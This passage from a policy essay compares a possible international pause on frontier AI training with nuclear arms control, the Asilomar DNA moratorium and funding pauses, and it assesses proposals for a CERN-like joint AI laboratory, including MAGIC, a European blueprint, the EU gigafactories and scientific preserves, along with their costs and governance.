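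Nuclear inspectors can also collect the distinctive particles that enriching uranium scatters, an advantage that chip inspectors would lack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can confirm, whereas no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a good objection to a treaty that limits what models can do. A limit on compute largely avoids it, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but compute is only a rough guide to danger.

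### An IAEA for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, companies play a larger role, and governments do not agree on the risks. Some also point out that nuclear technology has no equivalent to a released AI model, which anyone can copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more enthusiastic and count the IAEA and the chemical weapons ban's inspectors among the strongest precedents.

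The IAEA seems a reasonable template for tracking declared chips but a poor one for controlling AI models already in circulation. The political bargain behind it is a worse fit for a training pause. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries keep their nuclear weapons and the others agree not to acquire any, while a pause would mainly restrict the two leaders, the United States and China. One work in the review argues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China may share an interest in keeping powerful AI from everyone else long before they agree to limit themselves.

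### Pauses by scientists and funders

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried mainly about bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics and bacteria carrying genes from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it.

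The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) listed a few experiments that should still wait, including any that used more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. Like a compute threshold, that limit relied on a quantity that is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

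The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall. The original fears now look greatly overstated. Self-interest also helped the pause succeed. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that the researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

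Commercial interest soon strained the rules. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and joined a race to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a rival team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, the team kept working with the results for several weeks before destroying them. Genentech built the gene artificially, which the strictest rules did not cover, and won the race.

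Researchers observed the pause while there were no products to sell, then broke or avoided the rules once there were. A $100,000 investment funded Genentech's early work on insulin, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion. AI developers would therefore have much more reason to look for gaps in a training limit, such as forms of post-training it did not count.

A government can also pause research by withholding money. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such experiments individually.

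Compliance was easy to check because researchers had to describe their plans to the agency that funded them. But the pause did not apply to private or foreign laboratories, and officials took three years to agree on the rules that ended it. AI companies pay for their own training runs, so to enforce a pause governments would have to control something else the companies need, most obviously chips.

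### Which cases to count

Supporters of an AI pause can cite Asilomar and the INF Treaty, and opponents can cite Baruch and Biopreparat, but these selected cases are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Countries tend to sign treaties they expect to be able to verify or don't mind keeping, so the record of signed treaties makes the next one look easier than it is. The failures are hard to interpret too. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and suggest learning from how the people involved made decisions instead of relying on that outcome.

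Successful cheating also goes unrecorded. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A system that caught only half of all violators would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three of three violators.

Literature reviews have their own selection problem. Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which probably left out some authors who thought nuclear history had no lessons for it. But Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

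Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the articles of their treaty but acknowledge that these show only that similar measures are feasible. Precedents for the separate articles also do not amount to a precedent for the whole treaty, and none of the cases discussed here combined inspections with an open-ended ban on civilian research.

A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. The closest cases to an AI pause are those in which the United States and the Soviet Union considered giving up something both still wanted. The Baruch Plan never took effect, and the nuclear test moratorium, which had no inspections, lasted less than three years. The INF Treaty, which had inspectors, lasted 31 years, but unlike AI, the missiles it banned were not something companies hoped to sell to the public.

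## Proposals for a CERN for AI

While the United Nations commission on atomic energy was failing to agree on the Baruch Plan, Oppenheimer was encouraging Europeans to share a physics laboratory. François de Rose, who represented France on the commission, described their conversation in a 2004 interview that CERN has republished. Oppenheimer thought fundamental physics would soon need machines that no single European country could afford, and that it would be unhealthy if Europeans had to do their research in the United States or the Soviet Union. CERN grew out of that idea, and since 2017 people have used its name for very different AI proposals. Some would give European scientists more computers, while one would outlaw frontier AI everywhere except in a single guarded laboratory.

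### How the original works

De Rose toured European capitals in 1949 and found little interest. Scientists feared that a big laboratory would take money from their own, and governments associated atomic research with the bomb. The breakthrough came in June 1950, when the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded a UNESCO conference to support regional laboratories. Twelve countries signed a convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. According to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, the countries wanted to stop the loss of scientists to America and to help unite post-war Europe.

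Sharing an accelerator made sense because ten small ones cannot replace one large one. Accelerators speed up particles and smash them into a target or into each other, and higher energies generally need a bigger machine. Many teams can use the same accelerator and analyse copies of the same data, and nobody expected to sell the results.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. According to the CERN Courier, the founders were reacting to the secrecy that had surrounded nuclear physics since the war. The convention still lets a member withhold its own information if sharing it would harm its security.

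Each member has one vote on the governing council. The council decides ordinary questions by simple majority, but it needs the votes of two thirds of all members to appoint a director-general and a unanimous vote to admit a new country. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. For 2026 CERN set their contributions at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, about €1.3 billion. Germany pays 20 percent of this, Britain 15 percent and France 13 percent. Estonia pays 0.17 percent and has the same vote. The large contributors have some protection in the finance committee, which advises the council. Recommending CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), for example, required a majority of countries that together paid at least 51 percent of the contributions. Germany, Britain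 and France together pay 48.5 percent, so they could not block such a decision by themselves.

CERN now has 25 members and 11 associate members, including India and Brazil, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. The United States and Japan are observers for work on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, and China has a cooperation agreement. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. xAI's Colossus cost as much in hardware alone as CERN's members contribute in four or five years, although outside funding agencies also pay much of the cost of CERN's experiments.

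### Early plans for open research

The psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus called for an international AI project in a New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward* (2017, republished by Asharq Al-Awsat). Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies concentrated on narrow ones, such as placing advertisements. Marcus also considered OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, tiny compared with CERN. Marcus thought an organisation like CERN could teach machines to read, which would require building in explicit knowledge of how the world works as well as learning from data, and that the results would be a public good. The op-ed did not specify which countries should join or how much they should pay. Companies have since built systems that read very well, mostly by training larger models on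 more text, so the original scientific case for the project has largely gone.

Two European plans followed in 2018, and both aimed mainly to keep researchers from leaving for American companies. The plan for ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, called for government-funded laboratories in several countries to do basic research independent of industry. CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, proposed a network of research centres around a central hub with computing on the scale of Google's. ELLIS became a network of research groups, and CLAIRE's hub was never built.

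In March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the German non-profit LAION petitioned for almost the opposite. It wanted several countries to fund a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, where researchers would train large models and release them openly. LAION argued that outside scientists could study the safety of such models only if they had access to them. Once released, however, the models could not have been recalled. The centre would have had enough chips for the 35-day training run calculated earlier.

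In 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a more modest facility, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, to help academics in all fields use AI. Critics told Science|Business that the plan was too narrow, was spread across too many places and lacked a concrete budget.

### One laboratory with exclusive rights

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold everywhere else, and cloud companies would have to refuse them. The suggested threshold was 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty two years later, and it would fall as training methods improved. Members would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries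 that stayed out or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues think that enforcing the limit domestically would need no new monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. This tracking would not be enough to monitor developers that own their machines, such as Google, Meta and xAI.

The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for new designs that were equally capable and provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build stronger ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far that safer designs can match today's, so the laboratory might spend many years on the first step.

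MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the profits. The MIRI treaty offers its members safety and continued use of existing AI, while MAGIC would also offer its members a share in new AI systems.

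Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the moratorium, but only a small group of vetted experts to work in the laboratory. The experts' work would be compartmentalized and done on computers cut off from the internet. They would face prison for leaking secrets and could not do similar work after they left. Most members would therefore have to trust a laboratory whose most important work they could not inspect, and the paper does not explain how members would vote on the laboratory's work. Singapore is one suggested location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

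Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from 1942 to 1946 despite employing some 130,000 people. It kept the secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb, passed the design to the project's main rival, the Soviet Union. A theft from MAGIC could be especially harmful because the laboratory would be looking for ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. Anyone who stole such a method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Letting up to nine laboratories pursue their own ideas instead might speed up safety research, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, but there would be more places to steal from.

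Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how much MAGIC would cost, and they deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to it. Companies could keep selling narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection, but would lose the right to train frontier models. MAGIC resembles CERN only slightly. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of scarce equipment in one place, but its largest machines are unique because they are so expensive, and no law stops another country from building one.

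Other proposals vary the idea. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global limit on compute, so that MAGIC's scientists would not be drawn into a race. A proposal published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) would put all frontier training in one facility but share the finished models with the world under the supervision of a separate inspection agency. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, imagines companies and countries merging their frontier work in one secure project. He leaves open which countries would take part, what would persuade companies to join and whether the project would build on existing firms.

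At least one company leader likes the general idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

### A blueprint for a European competitor

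The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and does not involve a pause. It describes an institute that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe less dependent on American technology. The institute would study how models work and how to make them reliable, turn the best ideas into large systems, and develop applications and hardware.

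They would organise the research more like ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet, than like CERN. Programme directors would have money and wide freedom to support teams in universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle work that needed secrecy or close cooperation. A board of member countries would make the final decisions, advised by two expert boards, one overseeing the institute's mission and the other the scaling and release of models. The institute would also decide in advance which new controls, such as security clearances, to introduce if its models became dangerous enough.

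The founding members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later could become partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. Full members could use the most closely guarded models, and trusted companies could license models that the institute did not release openly. Petropoulos and colleagues also want clear rules for suspending or expelling members, for example for passing on technology without permission.

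The proposed institute would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, eight to nine times what CERN's members pay over the same period. About €25 billion would go on data centres. At 2025 prices, that would buy the hardware for roughly four machines the size of Colossus, with nothing left for buildings. AI chips last about four years, so the institute would soon have to start replacing them. The EU and national governments would provide much of the money. Companies would also invest at the start and could later fund particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property.

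CERN's treaty would not suit all this. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, a partnership under EU law that can mix public and private money, sell products and pay competitive salaries. They also expect it to be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. The legal form does not guarantee speed, however. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe, has had trouble with its restrictive hiring rules and unclear division of responsibilities.

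### What the European Commission has done

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European CERN for AI in July 2024. At a Paris summit in February 2025, she said the EU wanted to replicate CERN's success, as reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The money she announced there was for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

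The Commission invited bids for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the budget as up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, which the Commission expects to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Much less is certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money actually committed at about €1 billion. The rules of the call produce the same figure:

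| | First phase, EU money | Second phase, EU money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller projects | €100 million each | €400 million each |
| Up to three larger projects | €200 million each | €800 million each |
| All seven | €1 billion | €4 billion |

National governments would match the EU's €5 billion, for a total of €10 billion. Most of the computing power comes in the second phase. In the first phase, a smaller project needs only as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing public AI centre, but it must then triple its capacity, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026 and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so some sites might not open until 2029.

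Eighteen EU countries have signed up to jointly buy computing time from the gigafactories. The other nine include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Switzerland, where CERN is based, has no promised role either. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo in early 2025 that the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. The EU also depends on American hardware, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure it.

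The gigafactories are computing sites, and the call does not create a joint institute alongside them. Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would build and operate the sites. Businesses, universities and public authorities could use them to train models, adapt existing models or use finished ones. A site with 100,000 chips could carry out the 35-day run, but only if its other customers gave up their computing time for the whole period.

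Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, accuse the Commission of taking over a popular name and changing its meaning. They list six reasons for CERN's success: a treaty between governments, independence from industry and from any one government, a council of scientists and politicians, stable long-term funding, concentration in one place, and visiting scientists who take their knowledge home. The gigafactories would be scattered, get about two thirds of their money from private investors and have no shared scientific council. Hoos and Irgens are hardly neutral, since they lead CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), which has campaigned for its own version since 2018, but their description of the gigafactories is accurate. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would also fail their test, because it relies on private investors and EU law.

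The Commission has a separate plan for research, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. Hoos and Irgens see the Commission's AI-for-science work to date as mostly a bundle of research grants.

| Project | Purpose | Members | Money | Openness | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
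| CERN, 1954 | Particle physics | 25 countries | Governments, by national income | Publishes its results | Suppliers |
| Marcus's proposal, 2017 | Machines that can read | International, not specified | Not specified | Results for everyone | None; an alternative to their laboratories |
| ELLIS and CLAIRE, 2018 | Keeping talent in Europe | European countries | Mainly public | Open research | Partners, without control |
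| LAION's petition, 2023 | Open models | Several countries | Public | Releases its models | None; an alternative to their models |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Safe advanced AI | Any country that accepts the moratorium | Governments, amount not specified | Secret, with vetted results for members | Barred from frontier training |
| European blueprint, 2025 | Trustworthy AI and competitiveness | EU and trusted partners | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Some models open, others licensed | Investors, partners and licensees |
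| EU gigafactories, 2026 | Computing capacity | 18 EU countries | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Sells computing time | Builders, operators and customers |

MAGIC matters more for a training pause than the first and last of the AI-specific ideas because it would close every other site that could train a frontier model. The gigafactories would add as many as seven such sites, but these would be easy to inspect because their locations would be known and public bodies would be among their largest customers.

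### Pooling among middle powers

In January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said at Davos that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Hoos and Irgens want willing EU countries and others to start a CERN for AI without waiting for the Commission. Both appeals are about independence from the United States and China, and neither includes a budget or a limit on training.

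These sums are large for governments but not for the leading companies. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice what the Centre for Future Generations proposes to spend over three years. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026) predicts that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the frontier unless the leading companies paused. It proposes instead that countries agree on red lines and an inspection agency like the IAEA. The Centre for Future Generations cites DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources as evidence that a latecomer can still compete. But DeepSeek had an experienced team and models already in use, while a new institute would first have to agree on its members, hire staff and buy chips.

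## Whether the CERN model fits AI

Unlike CERN, a joint AI laboratory would have to catch up with companies that already own better machines, unless governments stopped those companies from training new models. Whether it would be worth the money therefore depends on what its members want it to do and what its rivals are allowed to do.

### Five concepts and five forces

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts for a CERN for AI, which capture different parts of what earlier writers meant by the term. This variety causes confusion. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, complained that some proposals are unclear about whether they aim for safety or greater capabilities. Wright also warned that the comparison with CERN can make people wrongly think they know how to build such an organisation.

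RAND's researchers propose comparing the concepts with Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy. The economist Michael Porter devised it to judge how strong a company's position in an industry would be. The five forces are existing rivals, possible new ones, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. A company's position is strong when all five are weak. The researchers think the tool can show which concepts would be most valuable and what their members would have to coordinate.

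A rough application shows how much the answer depends on the institute's job.

| Force | CERN | Joint laboratory that trains frontier models | Institute for safety research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rivals | Almost none at the highest energies | American and Chinese developers | Companies' safety teams, universities, national institutes |
| New rivals | The cost of a collider keeps them out | Better methods make entry cheaper | Anyone with a modest budget |
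| Substitutes | No other way to produce the same collisions | Companies' models, including free ones | Research on older or smaller models |
| Suppliers | Many engineering firms | A few chip companies and scarce researchers | The developers that control the best models |
| Customers | Physicists with nowhere else to go | Users who can buy a better model elsewhere | Developers who can ignore the results |

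A joint laboratory that trained frontier models would face little competition during a pause, which would remove its existing rivals and keep out new ones. People could still use the companies' existing models, but those would stop improving. A safety institute would depend mostly on developers, who would be both its suppliers and its customers.

Porter's five forces framework is limited here because it was made for businesses that want profits. An institute that gave away a reliable alignment method would earn nothing from it, but would have succeeded completely if every developer copied it. The framework is more useful for identifying who would have power over an institute than for measuring its value to the public.

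### Where the analogy holds

CERN had no private rivals when it began, because no company expected to make money from particle physics. In AI, companies own most of the computers and can outbid governments for staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most American government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A joint laboratory that paid civil service salaries would lose many of the people it most needed.

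CERN's research also had little direct military or commercial use, so its members gave up almost nothing by publishing it. An AI model that finds security holes in software is worth a lot of money and helps attackers as well as defenders. A joint AI institute could partly address the commercial problem by publishing its safety findings while its members owned other inventions collectively or licensed them cheaply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares this arrangement with CERN's handling of intellectual property. It would not address military use, because a government with a licence could still use the model for cyberattacks.

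The third difference is that AI chips are much easier to divide up than a particle accelerator. Physicists needed a single accelerator, which also takes a huge amount of underground space, as the forum post *Building big science from the bottom up* points out. A hundred AI teams with a thousand chips each can all do useful research without moving to a shared site. A frontier training run does need many closely connected chips, but only for some months, and an institute could in principle rent them.

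A finished model may be the closest thing AI has to a collider. Training one is expensive, but many teams could then study copies of it, just as physicists analyse copies of the same collision data. Outside scientists have little access to the inner workings of the leading companies' models, and a frontier model made for research would give them that access. Unlike collision data, however, copies of a frontier model might hurt people.

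An institute does not have to match CERN in every respect. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that CERN also inspired organisations in astronomy and molecular biology. Biologists have no single giant machine, and drug companies make plenty of money from their discoveries. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory has still worked well for decades, but it does not try to outcompete those companies.

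### What a CERN-sized budget would buy

CERN's members contribute about $1.5 billion a year. The table compares this with several AI projects. Its first row uses Fithian's estimate in Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra's training run occupied 100,000 chips for four to six months. It also assumes that each chip cost $35,000, including its share of the other hardware, as in xAI's Colossus, and that the hardware lasts four years.

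| Item | Cost | Years of CERN contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware time for GPT-6 Astra's training run | $0.3–0.4 billion | 0.2–0.3 |
| Hardware for Colossus, 2025 | $7 billion | 4.7 |
| European blueprint for a CERN for AI, three years | €30–35 billion | 23–27 |
| First stage of OpenAI's Stargate data centres | $100 billion | 67 |
| Anthropic's compute agreements, 11 months to August 2026 | Up to $517 billion | About 345 |

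The last figure is The Information's estimate, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Much of that money is committed over several years, so it is not comparable with annual spending. Petropoulos and colleagues compare their European plan with the Stargate figure. Their plan is expensive for public research. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts its cost at a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

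The estimate understates Astra's cost because Fithian said the run took more than 100,000 chips, newer chips cost more, and the figure leaves out electricity, buildings, staff and failed experiments. Even if the true cost were three times higher, an organisation with CERN's income could pay for one such run a year if it could rent the chips. But it could not afford to keep up with rivals that spent dozens of times as much. To do so, it would have to own or reserve a large cluster, replace the hardware every few years, and run the many experiments that come before a successful model.

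A pause would change this calculation more than any plausible budget increase. If nobody could train a better model, the institute would not need a bigger cluster every year, and a fixed budget could support research for a long time.

### Why an institute and a pause might need each other

A joint laboratory cannot restrain companies that keep racing. *Who Can Say No?* points out that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. A laboratory owned by 20 governments would be in the same position unless those governments also limited everyone else.

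A pause also depends on a joint institute, because much of the alignment research needed to end the pause involves training models. A joint institute would allow some training where rival countries could watch it. It would also employ researchers who might otherwise look for work in a secret project. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set a precedent in 1992, when they agreed to create a centre in Moscow that would pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

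An institute could also give countries a reason to join a pause. Ho and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative ideas, that access to jointly held AI could reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limit military AI. The institute could also make a pause cheaper to monitor by concentrating the permitted research in a few places. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

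However, a pause does not strictly need a new institute. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries continue safety research, and training takes place only in audited clusters, which need not belong to a joint laboratory. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a simpler version in which a company moves its compute from capability research to safety research. This version works only if auditors can distinguish safety research from capability research.

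A joint institute would make that judgement easier, because scientists from rival countries would do the research together instead of inspecting each other's work. But a six-month pause would end long before countries had agreed on a building, so the case for an institute is much stronger if the pause is meant to last for years. A joint frontier laboratory needs a pause more than an institute does, because without a pause it would have to compete with the companies from the day it opened.

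### Scientific preserves

The hardwired pause would include a small version of such an institute in the form of internationally governed research sites, which Eichengreen and his co-authors call "scientific preserves" in their Mint op-ed. Scientists there could still use training-capable chips if they declared their work and did it openly.

The MIRI treaty would allow something similar through supervised training runs, without requiring international ownership. A preserve would differ mainly in who controlled the chips. Under the treaty, a company could still own them, while under a mature hardwired pause, the preserves might hold nearly all the training chips still in legal use.

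The op-ed does not give a size for the preserves, and choosing one would be difficult. The table assumes that GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 chips for five months, and that a preserve would use all its chips to repeat that run.

| Chips in the preserve | Hardware at 2025 prices | Time to repeat Astra's run | After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $35 million | 42 years | 4.6 years |
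| 10,000 | $350 million | 4.2 years | 5.6 months |
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | 5 months | 17 days |

With 10,000 chips, scientists could train many small and medium-sized models and study how training changes them. The hardware would cost about a quarter of one year's contributions to CERN, and governments might pay nothing for it if they used chips that companies had to retire anyway. At first such a preserve could not produce a frontier model in any reasonable time. But if methods kept improving at the assumed rate, then after two years it could match Astra with less than six months of training. So besides limiting the number of chips, inspectors would have to cap the size of each training run and lower the cap as methods improved.

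CERN publishes its results, but doing the same could also be risky for a preserve. It might discover how to train powerful models with much less compute, and publishing that would help anyone who had kept hidden chips. Its scientists could instead share such work only with vetted colleagues from the member countries. Fewer outsiders could then check what they were doing, but that seems better than shortening the pause for everyone.

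The host country could also seize the site. Spreading the preserves over several countries, as the American plan of 1946 proposed for nuclear plants, would limit what any one host could gain. If the United States and China hosted equal shares, neither would get a lead in chips by seizing its own, though both might still be tempted to if the agreement looked likely to collapse.

### Objections to a joint laboratory

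**A public laboratory would add a competitor.** If it caught up with the companies, there would be one more developer at the frontier, which makes every developer less careful in several of the race models discussed above. If it failed to catch up, as *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts, governments would have wasted a great deal of money.

Supporters reply that a joint laboratory could compete on reliability instead of capability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that high-value industries need to control and trust their AI tools before using them widely, and that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China are well placed to supply such tools. It cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents. Airbus is the better comparison, since it entered a commercial market that American companies dominated. But Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more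 aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Aircraft designs can sell for decades, while AI developers now replace their best models about once a year. Established AI companies can also sell reliable models.

The essay favours combining a pause with a merger of the leading companies' projects. It calls this unlikely because merging rival companies is much harder than creating an institution, and their chief executives would resist. Brundage, who proposes a merged project, acknowledges that nobody has a detailed plan that would suit the companies and countries involved.

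Making it legal for only one laboratory to train frontier models would concentrate power, because whoever controlled that laboratory could decide what the most capable AI would do and who could use it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes a shareholder system that would pay members dividends from commercial models and give participating countries and companies access to data and research. This system would not spread control of the laboratory.

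Governments would find it hard to agree on voting rules. The United States is unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per country, but votes in proportion to computing capacity would give it control. A joint laboratory would also concentrate power, but so would a pause without one, because the companies whose models were already approved would face no new competitors. The laboratory would at least answer to several governments. Concentration of power is therefore an objection to any permanent monopoly, public or private, more than to a joint laboratory.

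Ho and colleagues point out that scientists with access to an advanced model could copy its parameters, imitate it through distillation, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. A joint laboratory would employ people from many countries, and some of their governments would want them to do this. Securing models is a large job even for one company. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

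Concentrating the work would also leave fewer places to defend. Suppose five developers each have a 5 percent chance a year of losing a model to thieves, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses a model in a given year is then 23 percent. A single laboratory could be four times as vulnerable as each developer, with a 20 percent chance, and a theft would still be slightly less likely. This holds only if the laboratory replaces the developers, because otherwise it adds a sixth target.

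**A CERN for AI would take too long to set up.** Seifert writes in *All sounds good except when you look* that the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, and that the twelve founding countries took almost four and a half years to negotiate and ratify CERN. If leading AI supercomputers kept doubling in performance every nine months, they would become 64 times as fast in that time, and a laboratory planned around the machines available at the start would have an obsolete plan when it opened.

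Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of countries deal with urgent risks first, while broad membership matters more for long-term consensus. A small group could start sooner, but it would still have to make quick decisions later, such as whether to stop a training run that had begun to look dangerous. Members could let a director stop a run immediately and require a vote to restart it, so that slow negotiations among members would delay progress rather than safety measures.

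One objection to a CERN for AI is that the United States or China would refuse to join. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a columnist compared the cooperation in Plan A to a fairy tale. According to the same article, China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. China may therefore be willing to join an international body, but would prefer one it had helped to design, and the United States might have the same preference.

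One alternative is to go ahead without China. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, alongside three other institutions for regulation and inspection. The case for the partnership is that a joint allied project would be more legitimate and more secure, and that access to chips would give countries a reason to join. It might slow the race among American companies by bringing them together. But China would probably see it as a larger American competitor, which makes it a poor basis for a pause that needs Chinese consent.

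The Blueprint would go ahead without either country, though all other countries combined have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. They might build a useful model with that, but they could not slow those two countries by refusing to race.

### An institute for safety research only

Many of these problems would be smaller if the institute did not try to build the world's best model. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, compared four possible institutions in 2023. Only one, an AI Safety Project, closely resembles CERN. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to companies' models.

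| Institution | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on, like the UN's climate panel | Little research to summarise; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps inspect | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it, especially with poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology; lack of skills and infrastructure to use it |
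| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research | Access to models; taking researchers away from companies |

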